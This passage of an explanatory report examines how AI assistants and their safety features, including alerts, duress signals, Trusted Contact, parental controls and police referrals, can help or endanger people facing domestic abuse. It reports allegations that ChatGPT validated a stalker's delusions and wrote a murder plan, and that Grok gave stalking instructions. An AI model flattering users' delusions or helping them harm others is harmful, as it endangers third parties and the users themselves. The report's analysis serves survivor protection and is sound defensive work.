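Hiding the whole app is another option. Since 2024, iPhones and many Android phones have let users lock apps and hide them from the home screen. Some support apps are also disguised. Aspire News, an American app, looks like a news reader but has a section on getting help with abuse. The disguise might fool a partner who flicks through the user's phone, but not one who looks up the app's name, because public descriptions explain it. A partner may also find a hidden app in the app store's download history, and the user then has to explain why she hid it.

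A general-purpose assistant app may not need a disguise, since many people have such apps for work or recipes. A user's messages are more likely to give her away than the app's icon. Abusers could also use disguised apps, and stalkerware makers already disguise theirs.

### Alerts, access lists and separate profiles

A login alert, such as an email about a new device, can show a user that an abuser has signed in to her account, but it doesn't hide anything from him. It fails if he reads the email before she does or uses her phone.

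A list of devices with access to the account is harder for an abuser to hide than an email. eSafety complains that many smart devices lack an easily accessible list. It also cites research that found the websites for managing such devices often didn't alert users to login attempts, so abusers could change settings secretly. An assistant's list would be more useful if it showed when each device last opened the account. The user could then check whether "Chrome on Windows" had been active while she was at work.

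Deciding who else should get an alert is harder. The IBM guide by Burne James and colleagues recommends notifying all users of a shared service about changes and actions. Two of the guide's invented examples show how this can help or harm. In one, Rob turns up the heating, his partner Angus secretly turns it down from his phone, and Rob starts to doubt his own memory. A record of who changed the temperature would help him. In the other, Alex buys clothes through a shopping account he shares with his abusive partner, Lana. The app notifies her, and she restricts his access to money for a week.

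The guide notes the conflict and suggests letting users decide. But on a shared account, the abuser may choose the settings. A safer default for an assistant would be to alert people when someone gains access to their data, but not when someone loses access or when another user does something else. A woman would then learn that a new laptop had opened her account, and her husband wouldn't get an email when she removed it, though he would still find out the next time he tried to sign in.

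Separate profiles give each person who shares a device or subscription their own history and memory, ideally behind their own passcode. They prevent many accidental discoveries, such as an assistant mentioning one person's plans to another. They don't help if the person watching the user knows her passcode, makes her unlock the profile or controls the device as its administrator. If nobody else at home uses a passcode, that person may also ask what she has to hide. A company can make her passcode less conspicuous by giving everyone on a family plan a locked profile from the start.

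### Keeping hotline calls off the phone bill

The closest legal precedent for hiding a survivor's activity is a set of US rules on phone call logs. The *Safe Connections Act of 2022* required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, to consider requiring them to omit calls to abuse hotlines from the logs customers see. The FCC adopted rules for this in *Supporting Survivors of Domestic and Sexual Violence* (2023).

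The commission sets up a central database of hotline numbers. Phone companies download it and remove matching calls and texts from paper bills, websites and apps. Customer service staff can't read the removed entries out over the phone. The companies must remove each entry completely rather than blank out the number, because a blanked-out line would show an abuser that something had been hidden. They must also keep their internal records so that police and courts can still get evidence.

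The rule applies to everyone, so phone companies don't have to work out who is being abused, and survivors don't have to ask for protection. The FCC keeps the full database of hotline numbers private because an abuser could use it to stop someone from reaching the hotlines. It told its staff to explore a tool that would let a survivor check whether a single number is on the list without allowing anyone to reconstruct the whole list.

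The rule doesn't cover the phone's own list of recent calls, so a partner holding the phone can still see the number. It also excludes business accounts, because the FCC reasoned that a caller is more anonymous when many people share a phone system. A woman who works for her husband in a three-person firm doesn't have that anonymity.

Survivors also can't assume that the protection has begun. Phone companies got at least eight months to prepare after the commission published the database's format. TLP's *WCB Releases Download Data File Specifications for the Domestic Violence Hotline Database* (2024) dates that publication to 20 December 2024, so the duty couldn't start before 20 August 2025. It is unclear whether it has started since. Since 15 July 2024, companies have had to comply with another part of the act, which lets survivors separate their line from a phone plan they share with an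 abuser (FCC, 2024).

If an assistant shows a list of links the user has opened, the company could easily copy the rule by leaving hotlines off the list for everyone. Hiding whole conversations automatically would be much harder. A phone company only has to match a number against a list, but an assistant would have to judge what a conversation was about. It would miss some chats about abuse and hide other chats that people wanted to keep visible, so it's better to let users choose which conversations to hide.

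The FCC's distinction between the call logs customers see and the records phone companies keep internally also limits how much hiding entries helps abusers, because a court can still obtain the internal records. But if an assistant company kept hidden chats for years, hackers could steal them and an abuser's lawyer could demand them. This would expose more than a phone company's record that a call took place, because the chats would contain everything the user said.

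### Duress signals

A duress signal is a code, gesture or action by which a user tells a helper that she is not free, without alerting the person controlling her. The best-known version for computers is a panic password. The user has one password for ordinary use and another for when someone is forcing her to log in. Both seem to work, but the panic password also warns the system that she is being forced.

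Clark and Hengartner showed in *Panic Passwords* (2008) that having one real password and one panic password is safe only in narrow circumstances. A coercer who knows how the system works can demand both and make the user log in with each. He can also make her write both down and then choose one himself at random, which gives him an even chance of getting the real one.

One panic-password scheme uses five dictionary words as the real password and treats any other five dictionary words as a panic password. A user can then invent as many convincing passwords as someone coercing her demands. A typing error usually produces something that isn't a word, which the system rejects, so she is unlikely to raise the alarm by accident.

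For any duress signal to be safe, what the coercer sees must look the same whether or not she sends it. If $o$ is anything he can observe, then

$$P(o \mid \text{signal}) = P(o \mid \text{no signal}).$$

If a product feature hides a user's request for help, nothing the person watching sees should make them more or less likely to think the user has asked for it. The request has to stay hidden afterwards as well as on the screen when it is made, because a new entry in the settings or an unexpected phone call can also reveal it.

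A change in the assistant's tone would break the rule. Suppose the assistant becomes noticeably gentle in 60% of conversations where the user has sent a signal and in 5% of the others. A husband who thought there was a 10% chance that his wife had sent one would raise his estimate to 57% after a gentle reply. A sudden switch to short, formal answers could be just as revealing. He can also type the same request on his own phone and compare the replies. Replies vary anyway, so one difference proves little, but he can repeat the test to see whether the difference persists.

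Other parts of the product could expose a user even if the assistant's reply doesn't change. Some assistants show a summary of the model's reasoning, and a line such as "The user may be under duress" would put the user in danger if the person watching saw it. The assistant might also title the chat "Safety concerns" or save a note about the user's situation. A company would have to check all of these places before offering a duress signal.

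Suppose a company announces on a help page that users can type "blue umbrella" to tell its assistant that someone is forcing them to type. A husband who monitors his wife's device can read that page too. He can forbid the phrase, search her history for it, or type it himself to see what happens. She might even get into trouble for mentioning a real umbrella.

Published code words can work when a helper can separate the person seeking help from the person controlling them. In 2021 the British government introduced "Ask for ANI", a phrase that people can use in participating pharmacies to get help with domestic abuse. A victim's partner may know what the phrase means, but staff can take the victim into a consulting room alone, whereas an AI assistant has no way to separate them.

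A secret word she chooses herself would be safer, but she would need a private moment to set it up. The settings page would have to look the same whether or not someone had chosen a word. If he demanded the word, she would need to be able to give him a false one that seemed to work. She also shouldn't arrange a code in an ordinary chat, for example by writing, "If I mention the weather in Leeds, he's making me type this," because he could find that sentence in her history or in the assistant's memory. An assistant asked to do this should warn her of that risk rather than simply agree.

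Even a perfectly secret signal has limited uses. Clark and Hengartner were interested in online voting, where a system could accept a coerced vote and not count it, because nobody can see which votes in a secret ballot were counted. But a man who orders his wife to send him £5,000 will notice if the money doesn't arrive. A signal could still do things he can't see, such as save a copy of the conversation or alert someone she has named in advance (OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets users name such a person). But signalling is a risk, and she takes it for nothing if nobody is ready to respond.

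### The cost to honesty

A hidden feature could require an assistant to mislead whoever is using the device. If an agent secretly blocks a transfer and blames a technical fault, it has lied to that person. Anthropic's published rules for Claude prohibit even white lies, although they allow it to withhold information.

A company can often protect a survivor by withholding information, without lying. A phone bill that leaves out hotline calls is incomplete, but the rule for leaving them out is public. An assistant company could similarly state publicly that some chats don't appear in the history. If a man asks the assistant whether his wife has deleted anything, it can truthfully answer that the visible history may be incomplete and that it can't list what is missing. It should give everybody the same answer, whether or not there are hidden chats.

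False error messages are harder to defend. If a duress detector triggered them, most people who got one would probably not be under duress. Some would miss a rent payment or spend an hour trying to fix a fault that didn't exist. Once abusers heard about the practice, they might also blame their partners for real outages.

The case for misleading whoever is watching the user is stronger if she agreed to it in advance, for example by setting up a panic password. Even then, an assistant could usually give a vague but true answer, such as "I can't complete this transfer." This gives the coercer less information than an elaborate excuse, provided the assistant uses the same words for ordinary failures.

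### What people asked of chatbots for survivors

For *Designing Chatbots to Support Victims and Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, Saglam and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts from organisations such as charities and law enforcement, and analysed the content of support websites. They stress emotional support, transparency about the chatbot and a safe, confidential space. They also identify situations in which they don't recommend AI systems such as ChatGPT at all. These are professionals' views, and survivors may have different priorities.

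*From needs assessment to usability testing* (2025) reports the European AinoAid project's interviews with 80 survivors in Austria, Germany, Finland, France and Spain. Most had little experience of chatbots, but they liked the idea of one designed to help with domestic violence. They emphasised data safety and wanted the chatbot to be accessible and easy to use.

The researchers then surveyed 669 users of the finished chatbot in Germany. They rated it well overall and gave their highest ratings to how safe it felt. The users wanted more empathy, more personal information, practical guidance and direct links to services. They also wanted it to understand them better and remember what they had told it.

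That last request conflicts with the survivors' concern about data. If the chatbot keeps a woman's story only until she closes the page, she doesn't have to repeat herself during the conversation and leaves less data behind. But if the story is still there next week, her partner may be able to open it. As a compromise, the chatbot could let her save a short summary somewhere she considers safe, though she would then have to protect it.

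AinoAid's developers, who also evaluated it, conclude that it works as a "safe, accessible, and effective gateway", but the survey doesn't establish this. Users can report feeling safe without knowing who else can read their screen, and the survey didn't measure whether the chatbot protected anyone from violence.

AinoAid's developers planned for misuse by violent partners. The assistant draws its answers from material written by domestic violence experts and avoids instructions that could put survivors at greater risk. It directs people who use violence to services that can help them stop. It also removes names and addresses that users type. It advises users to find a secure device, browse privately and clear their history, although a suddenly empty history can make an abuser suspicious.

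If AinoAid's software detects a risk, it adds a card with helplines and local services. Someone monitoring the device would learn less from this card than from one in a general-purpose assistant, because the whole AinoAid website is obviously about domestic violence.

Butterby and Lombard (2024), who worked on another European chatbot for survivors, warn that many existing apps are built on the wrong assumption that a survivor has private access to her phone. An app that uses her location to find a nearby service may also help an abuser track her. They were unsure who would maintain their own chatbot once the project's funding ended. An abandoned chatbot could keep sending women to shelters that have closed. Women's services know about abuse but often lack money and technical staff, while technology companies tend to have both but know less about abuse.

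### Testing a product against an abusive partner

Companies usually test how easily people can use a product. eSafety recommends that they also do "abusability testing", which measures how easily an abuser could misuse it. Researchers have already tested common smart devices this way, during setup and in ordinary use.

eSafety mentions that xAI's chatbot Grok, when asked how to stalk an ex, reportedly gave step-by-step instructions and named spyware to install. A tester could have found that failure with a single question. Testing what an abuser can do with someone else's account takes more preparation, because the tester has to act as someone who already has the password.

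To test chat memory, one tester could play a woman who tells an assistant that she is seeing a solicitor on Thursday and then deletes the chat. Another could play her husband, who has read the product's help pages and has ten minutes with her unlocked phone. The results below are for an invented product with weak protections.

| What he tries | What he learns or changes | What the product tells her | A possible fix |
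|---|---|---|---|
| He opens the memory settings. | He sees a saved note about the solicitor. | Nothing | Ask before saving sensitive details, and offer to delete related notes when she deletes a chat. |
| He asks, "What am I doing this week?" | The assistant mentions the appointment. | Nothing, if he deletes the question | Don't bring up sensitive notes in answer to a general question. |
| He requests a copy of her data. | He gets her saved chats and notes. | It sends an email, which he deletes. | Wait a day before releasing the data, and show a notice in the app. |
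| He turns memory back on after she has turned it off. | He can read new notes later. | Nothing | Show that memory is on at the start of the next chat. |
| He adds the note "I often imagine things." | Future replies may encourage her to doubt herself. | Nothing | Show when and how each note entered the memory. |

The last attempt may be the cruellest, though it doesn't reveal any of her secrets. If she later asks whether her husband could be moving her keys, the assistant might gently remind her that she often imagines things. IBM's guide warns designers not to let one user change the "truth" or history without other users knowing.

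The testers should then try to defeat the fixes. A day's delay before releasing the data doesn't help if he checks her phone every evening and hides the notice before she sees it. Requiring a passcode to open the memory settings won't stop him if he knows it. Showing where a note came from helps her spot a false one, but he could also learn from it when she contacted the solicitor. The safest fix is not to save the appointment, so that there is no note for him to find.

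Testers should repeat the test with the husband as the account's owner, and again with the couple living apart. They should also check what the woman can do. If she can't find the memory settings herself, the design has failed, even if her husband can't find them either. eSafety recommends involving people with experience of abuse in designing the fixes, since they may think of threats that the testers miss.

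### What the guidance asks for and what is binding

Burne James and colleagues ask developers to consider how severe a harm would be as well as how likely it is. A rare way for an abuser to find a woman's new address can matter more than an error that annoys thousands of people. They also ask for clear privacy settings, careful defaults and minimal data collection. Their guide suggests renaming "Advanced settings" to "More options", so that less confident users don't leave the settings to a partner.

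The guide also warns companies against making decisions for victims. If an abuser is manipulating a woman through social media, it suggests letting her choose to receive alerts when someone changes her account. It advises against automatically reporting the abuse to the police, because that could escalate the abuse and take the decision away from her.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, also recommends abusability testing in *A safer life online for women and girls* (November 2025). To reduce stalking and coercive control, it suggests stronger account security, location sharing that is off by default, and privacy settings that users can change together instead of one at a time.

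| Guidance or rule | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's guide, by Burne James and colleagues | Clear settings, careful defaults and plans for abusers who are authorised users | No |
| eSafety's advice on smart devices | Safety by Design, abusability testing and the involvement of survivors | No, although eSafety has legal powers under other rules |
| Ofcom's guidance | Abusability testing, safer defaults and stronger account security | Its good-practice steps are voluntary, but it also describes duties under the Online Safety Act that are binding |
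| The FCC's rule on call logs | No hotline calls on the logs that customers see | Yes, for American phone companies, once the compliance date arrives |

One of the binding duties in Ofcom's guidance is to assess the risk of illegal activity on a service, including controlling or coercive behaviour. But the Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines. In November 2024 Ofcom explained that the act covered chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, which left some private conversations with a chatbot outside its scope.

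Ofcom plans to report in 2027 on how companies have responded to the guidance. Companies that ignore its voluntary steps mainly risk bad publicity.

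## Alerts, account bans and outside help

A company that runs an assistant can also act outside the conversation by closing an account or telling a friend, a parent or the police what someone typed. Any of these steps might save a life, but a company that can't tell who is typing may also not know who is safe to alert.

### From a flag to a ban or a police report

OpenAI says its software scans what users type and do for signs of violence or other banned activity. If it flags a conversation, trained staff read the flagged messages and those around them, and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A conversation can meet this standard even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon and a time, because someone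 planning violence may not tell a chatbot all three.

Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. A woman who spends weeks describing her husband's threats to kill her could write as much about violence as he would. If the software mistakes her for the person making the threats, it could end a conversation about how to stay safe.

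Reports to the police are rare. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI says it made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown, so nobody outside the company knows how many concerned a partner. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this is about one referral for every five million. Partner abuse affects millions of people a year in England and Wales alone, so even if every referral had been about a violent partner, OpenAI would have reported almost none of the cases. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which may give more detail.

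Most enforcement acts only against the user. If OpenAI bans an abuser, he learns that someone noticed what he was doing, and he may assume that his partner reported him even if software flagged him. If he was using her account, she loses it and any record of his threats saved there. She can appeal, and OpenAI has a form for people who can't open the account's email, which helps if he controls her inbox.

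### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adults choose someone they know to be alerted in a crisis. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can nominate one other adult, such as a friend, relative or carer, who then has a week to accept the invitation. Either person can end the arrangement later.

If OpenAI's software detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, ideally within an hour. If they also think the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

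The message to the contact names the user and says they discussed suicide in a worrying way. It asks the contact to check in and links to advice on doing so, but includes no transcript or details of the chat. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if the user doesn't receive the warning, nobody will review the conversation and the contact won't get a message.

The feature covers suicide, so a message about a violent husband wouldn't trigger it. But people who live with abuse are more likely to think about suicide, and a survivor may write about both in one message. A message such as "He says he'll take the children, and I don't want to be here any more" could well trigger an alert.

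### When the trusted contact is the abuser

She may have nominated her husband before he became violent, or because he told her to. He could also have picked up her unlocked phone, nominated himself and accepted the invitation on his own phone.

If OpenAI then alerts him, he learns that she has been talking to ChatGPT about suicide. He can't read the chat from his own account, but he now knows to look for it on her phone. He could also show the message to her family, or to a custody lawyer, as proof that she is unstable.

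| Safeguard | Does it help if the contact is the abuser? |
|---|---|
| The contact has to accept | No. It protects people who don't want the role, and he wants it. |
| ChatGPT warns the user first | Partly. She knows what may be coming, but he could also see the warning on her screen. |
| People review the chat | Only if they check whether she is afraid of the contact. |
| The alert contains no transcript | Yes, unless he can open her account. |
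| She can remove him | Yes, if she remembers that he is listed and he doesn't check. |
| Only one contact is allowed | No. She can't keep him listed to avoid a row and add her sister as well. |

The reviewers are probably the most useful safeguard, because they may be able to read what the user has said about her contact. OpenAI could show them the contact's name and tell them to hold back the alert if the chat suggests that the contact is hurting her. ChatGPT could offer her a helpline instead, since she has already described the danger.

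The warning could also name the contact and let her cancel the alert. Some people in a suicidal crisis would then cancel an alert that might have saved them, but the feature is optional and they could have removed the contact the day before. A narrower option would let her cancel only by choosing "This person isn't safe for me". Some users would choose it when it wasn't true, though probably fewer than would press a plain "Cancel" button.

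OpenAI advises users to choose someone they can be honest with. It could add that they shouldn't choose anyone who frightens them or checks their phone. Everyone would see the same sentence during setup, so it wouldn't single anybody out. A woman who wants to know whether her husband has nominated himself can look in the settings or ask ChatGPT, though the question will stay in her chat history.

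### When the parent is the danger

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to the account of a child aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the alerts they may then receive. Reviewers can alert a parent to a serious self-harm concern or to signs of disordered eating. OpenAI may also alert parents that it has permanently closed the account over violence, and it is gradually adding alerts for when ChatGPT ends a chat or suspends the account for that reason. None of these alerts includes the conversation.

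OpenAI acknowledges in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its announcement of parental controls, that some alerts will be false alarms, but thinks it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent. It was also working out when to contact the police, for example if a life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. This approach makes sense if the parent is safe, but if a girl writes that she wants to die because her father beats her, the alert may go to him.

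Alerts about violence could be worse than those about self-harm. Suppose she writes that she'll stab him if he touches her sister again. ChatGPT might end the chat, and her father might then receive a message that she had raised a serious concern about violence. OpenAI says these alerts may follow a different review process from self-harm alerts, so it isn't clear that anyone would check why she wrote it before the message was sent.

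A teenager whose ChatGPT account is linked to her father's can unlink it at any time, but OpenAI tells him if she does. She can't link to both parents at once, so if they are separated and her father linked first, her mother won't get the alerts. The linking steps OpenAI describes require only an invitation and an acceptance, with no proof that the adult is a parent. A 17-year-old's older boyfriend might therefore be able to link himself as her guardian and block her from ChatGPT every night by setting "quiet hours".

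Holding back the alert is harder to justify for a child than for an adult, since it could leave a suicidal 14-year-old with no help. It would be better to send the alert to someone else. Similarly, staff in British schools normally tell parents when they refer a child to social services, unless telling them would put the child at greater risk. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a teacher, and have reviewers contact that person when the chat describes abuse at home. Some teenagers would invent abuse to keep an alert from their parents, but an adult would still find out that they were in trouble.

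### How often parents actually get an alert

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that has recently used the name Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested the alerts for a report published in November 2026. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) describes how researchers set up accounts for four invented 13-year-olds in Ireland, the UK, the US and Canada, and linked each to an adult's account. They then sent prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and illegal drugs.

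The Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent one, and the American and Canadian parents none. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the group concluded that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a child appeared to be in crisis.

All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm. Drug use isn't on OpenAI's list of reasons to alert a parent, so the lack of alerts about drugs was expected. Disordered eating is on the list, but no parent received an alert when ChatGPT gave one of these "13-year-olds" a meal plan for a day with no calories. Four accounts are too few to estimate an alert rate or to show a real difference between countries.

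A larger test had similar results. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media in October 2026, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. They received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings.

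One crisis can take dozens of messages, so two alerts for 450 prompts doesn't mean that OpenAI missed 448 crises. OpenAI also warns that alerts may not work for a few hours after linking, which might explain why some new accounts triggered none. Still, the lack of alerts on more than a dozen accounts is hard to dismiss.

If alerts do depend on weeks of history, a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time may not trigger one. That would keep some abusive parents from finding out, but only by chance, and other teenagers would miss help their parents would have given. A caring parent might also take the lack of an alert as a sign that everything is fine.

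### Jane Doe's lawsuit

Alerts like these go to people connected with the user, which leaves out someone the user is threatening, as a case in California shows. On 9 April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe accused OpenAI of helping her ex-boyfriend stalk her. Most of what follows is her allegation, reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) and The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*.

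Doe alleges that after months of using GPT-4o, the man believed he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. In July 2025 she urged him to stop using ChatGPT and get professional help. He turned to ChatGPT instead, which told him he was in excellent mental health. He then used it to write clinical-looking reports that described her as disturbed and dangerous, and sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients.

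According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The next day a member of the safety team restored it, although it contained a chat titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. He later wrote to OpenAI's safety staff repeatedly, calling his situation life-threatening and copying Doe. In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing more.

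The man was arrested in January 2026 and charged with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial. Doe's lawyers say he was then released from a mental health facility because of a procedural failure by the state.

OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That seems inconsistent with the report Doe says she sent in November, unless OpenAI used "the situation" to mean something narrower, such as his release.

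On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. She had asked for more, including that OpenAI block him from opening new accounts and notify her if he tried to use ChatGPT. There seems to be little public reporting since then, so it is unclear whether the court extended the order.

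If Doe is right, the software did better than the person who checked it. The reviewer may have restored the account because they were looking for evidence of a weapon of mass destruction and found none. Reviewers should look for every danger in a chat log, including dangers the software didn't flag.

A company should also let the team that reads complaints see earlier flags, because a flag and a complaint together can be much stronger evidence than either alone. As an invented example, suppose one user in 1,000 is dangerous, and a dangerous user is 16 times as likely as anyone else to be flagged and 60 times as likely to be the subject of a complaint by someone named in the chats. A flag alone would raise the probability of danger to about 1.6%, and a complaint alone to about 6%. Together they would raise it to about 49%, if the two are independent.

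### Reporting someone else's account

Most people in Doe's position can't open the other person's chats, so they can't use the easiest way to report a conversation to OpenAI, which is to tap the thumbs-down under a message and choose "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI also has a web form for reporting content, but a stalking victim may have no ChatGPT message to report, only the documents someone has been sending to her boss.

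In September 2025, for CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers used the account of an invented 13-year-old in Dublin to report 20 harmful ChatGPT replies through OpenAI's reporting form. Two weeks later they had received one answer, which didn't identify the report it was about. The reports were about ChatGPT's replies rather than about another user, and OpenAI may have acted on some without answering. Even so, someone who is afraid of a stalker shouldn't rely on a form like this alone.

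To help the company find the right account, her complaint could give the man's name, the email addresses and phone numbers he uses, copies of what he sent, the dates, and the number of any police report or court order. She shouldn't sign in to his account to look for proof, since that could be illegal and might alert him. If she has a lawyer, the lawyer can ask the company to preserve the man's chats before it deletes them. The police can demand records that the company wouldn't give her.

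An abuser can fill in the same form. He might claim that his ex is threatening him and ask OpenAI to ban her. If OpenAI took his word for it, she could lose her account and the record of abuse she kept there. If he has her password, he could make a false report much more convincing by signing in as her and typing that she is going to kill him tonight. The reviewer would find the threat he described, and the police might go to her door.

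Even a reply to an abuser's complaint could help him, because "We have suspended this account" would confirm that his partner had one. Doe asked to be notified if her ex tried to use ChatGPT. That seems reasonable for a woman with a court order, but an abuser could use the same kind of notice to monitor his partner.

A company should therefore treat a complaint as a reason to look at an account, and act only on what it finds there. It can check whether the threats came from an unfamiliar device, though this won't help if someone else used the account holder's phone. It should suspend an account before deleting anything, so it can reverse a mistake. It could tell everyone who complains that it will review the report but can't discuss another person's account. That would frustrate someone like Doe, so the company could tell her more if a court or the police confirmed the danger.

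### When a company should call the police

If a man tells an AI assistant that he will kill his wife when she collects the children on Friday, the company that runs the assistant should tell the police. She may not know what he is planning. She hasn't confided in the assistant, so reporting him doesn't betray her trust or discourage her from asking it for help later.

OpenAI's rule covers this case, but it will miss most coercive control. A man who tracks his wife's phone, takes her wages and decides who she can see might never write anything that suggests imminent violence. A lower threshold would catch more men like him, but also many more innocent people, for the same reason that most duress flags would be wrong.

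Deciding whether to contact the police is harder if a woman writes that her husband strangled her last night. Strangulation is a known warning sign that a partner may later kill, and she may be unable to call for help herself. If a company contacts the police, she can truthfully tell her husband that she didn't call.

But he may not believe her, and the officers will eventually leave. They might also arrest her if he says she attacked him. She may be afraid of losing her children or being deported. The company may not have her address, or may have the address of whoever registered the account.

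Research on professionals who have to report abuse gives some idea of what automatic reporting could do. In 2020, Lippy and colleagues published a survey of survivors who had contacted the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. More than a third had avoided seeking help because they feared someone would report the abuse. Most of those whose request for help did lead to a report said the report made things worse. People who call a hotline aren't typical of all survivors, and they were describing doctors and counsellors rather than chatbots. But the women in the Australian study of clinic screening had similar fears about retaliation and child protection.

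If a rule to report every disclosure deterred the same share of survivors from confiding in an assistant, it would miss at least a third of the people it was meant to protect, and they would also lose the advice the assistant could have given them.

Assistants don't currently have the legal duties that therapists do. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) points out that the mandatory reporting rules for therapists didn't apply to ChatGPT. A therapist also knows who is in the room and can ask questions over several weeks before deciding that a patient is in danger.

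A user can also sincerely believe something false about a partner. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive, then wrote a plan for her to murder him. If the allegations are true, a report based on her account of the marriage would have sent the police after an innocent man, while a report based on the murder plan could have protected him.

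A company should call the police about a credible plan to hurt someone, whoever writes it. When a survivor describes what a partner has done to her, the assistant should tell her how to reach the police or an advocate and let her decide. IBM's guide for developers also advises against automatic reports. The hardest case is a woman who seems likely to be killed but asks that no one be told. A human reviewer might reasonably call the police anyway, but software shouldn't make that decision.

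The company could also warn the person in danger, which Doe says OpenAI failed to do. But it may not know how to reach her, and a message that her husband is planning to kill her could appear on a phone he is holding. The police can at least try to speak to her alone.

### What the law covers

In England and Wales, a person commits the offence of controlling or coercive behaviour by repeatedly or continuously controlling or coercing a partner, ex-partner or relative, if this seriously affects the victim and the person knows or ought to know that it will. The effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

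An abuser who uses an assistant to control his partner can still commit this offence, and his chats may help prove it. The offence doesn't apply to the company that runs the assistant, because the company isn't her partner or relative. It also doesn't cover a companion chatbot's manipulation of its own user, which McGlynn and colleagues treat as a separate form of abuse.

A proposed new offence of "dangerous deployment of an AI chatbot" would apply to any company or person that releases a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. Like dangerous driving and selling unsafe food, it would be a crime even if nobody got hurt. This would make cases easier to prove, because a prosecutor wouldn't have to show, for example, that a man stalked his ex because of what a chatbot wrote.

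One weakness is that McGlynn and colleagues describe the danger mainly as content that risks serious harm to users, whereas Doe is suing over what another user did to her. To protect people like her, the offence would have to clearly include harm to people who never used the chatbot.

"All reasonable steps" would also be hard to define. A service with a billion users will sometimes give a harmful reply however careful the company is. If prosecutors counted only those replies, companies might stop answering any question about tracking or controlling a partner, and survivors would lose access to advice. A court should therefore also consider whether the company tested how its chatbot answers survivors.

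McGlynn and colleagues also want the Online Safety Act to cover every chatbot and Ofcom's voluntary guidance on women's safety to become mandatory. They want a new AI Safety Act to require companies to assess the risk of violence against women and girls. Companies would also have to act quickly when they learned of harm and make it easy to report. If Doe's account is accurate, the duty to act quickly might have helped her more than a new crime, because she reported the man and says nobody followed up.

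They would also give individuals a clear right to sue over harm from a chatbot. Victims now have to rely on older law. Doe's claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI has contested similar claims in a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't have known in Doe's case if she can prove that its software flagged the man, an employee read his chats and she then wrote to the company.
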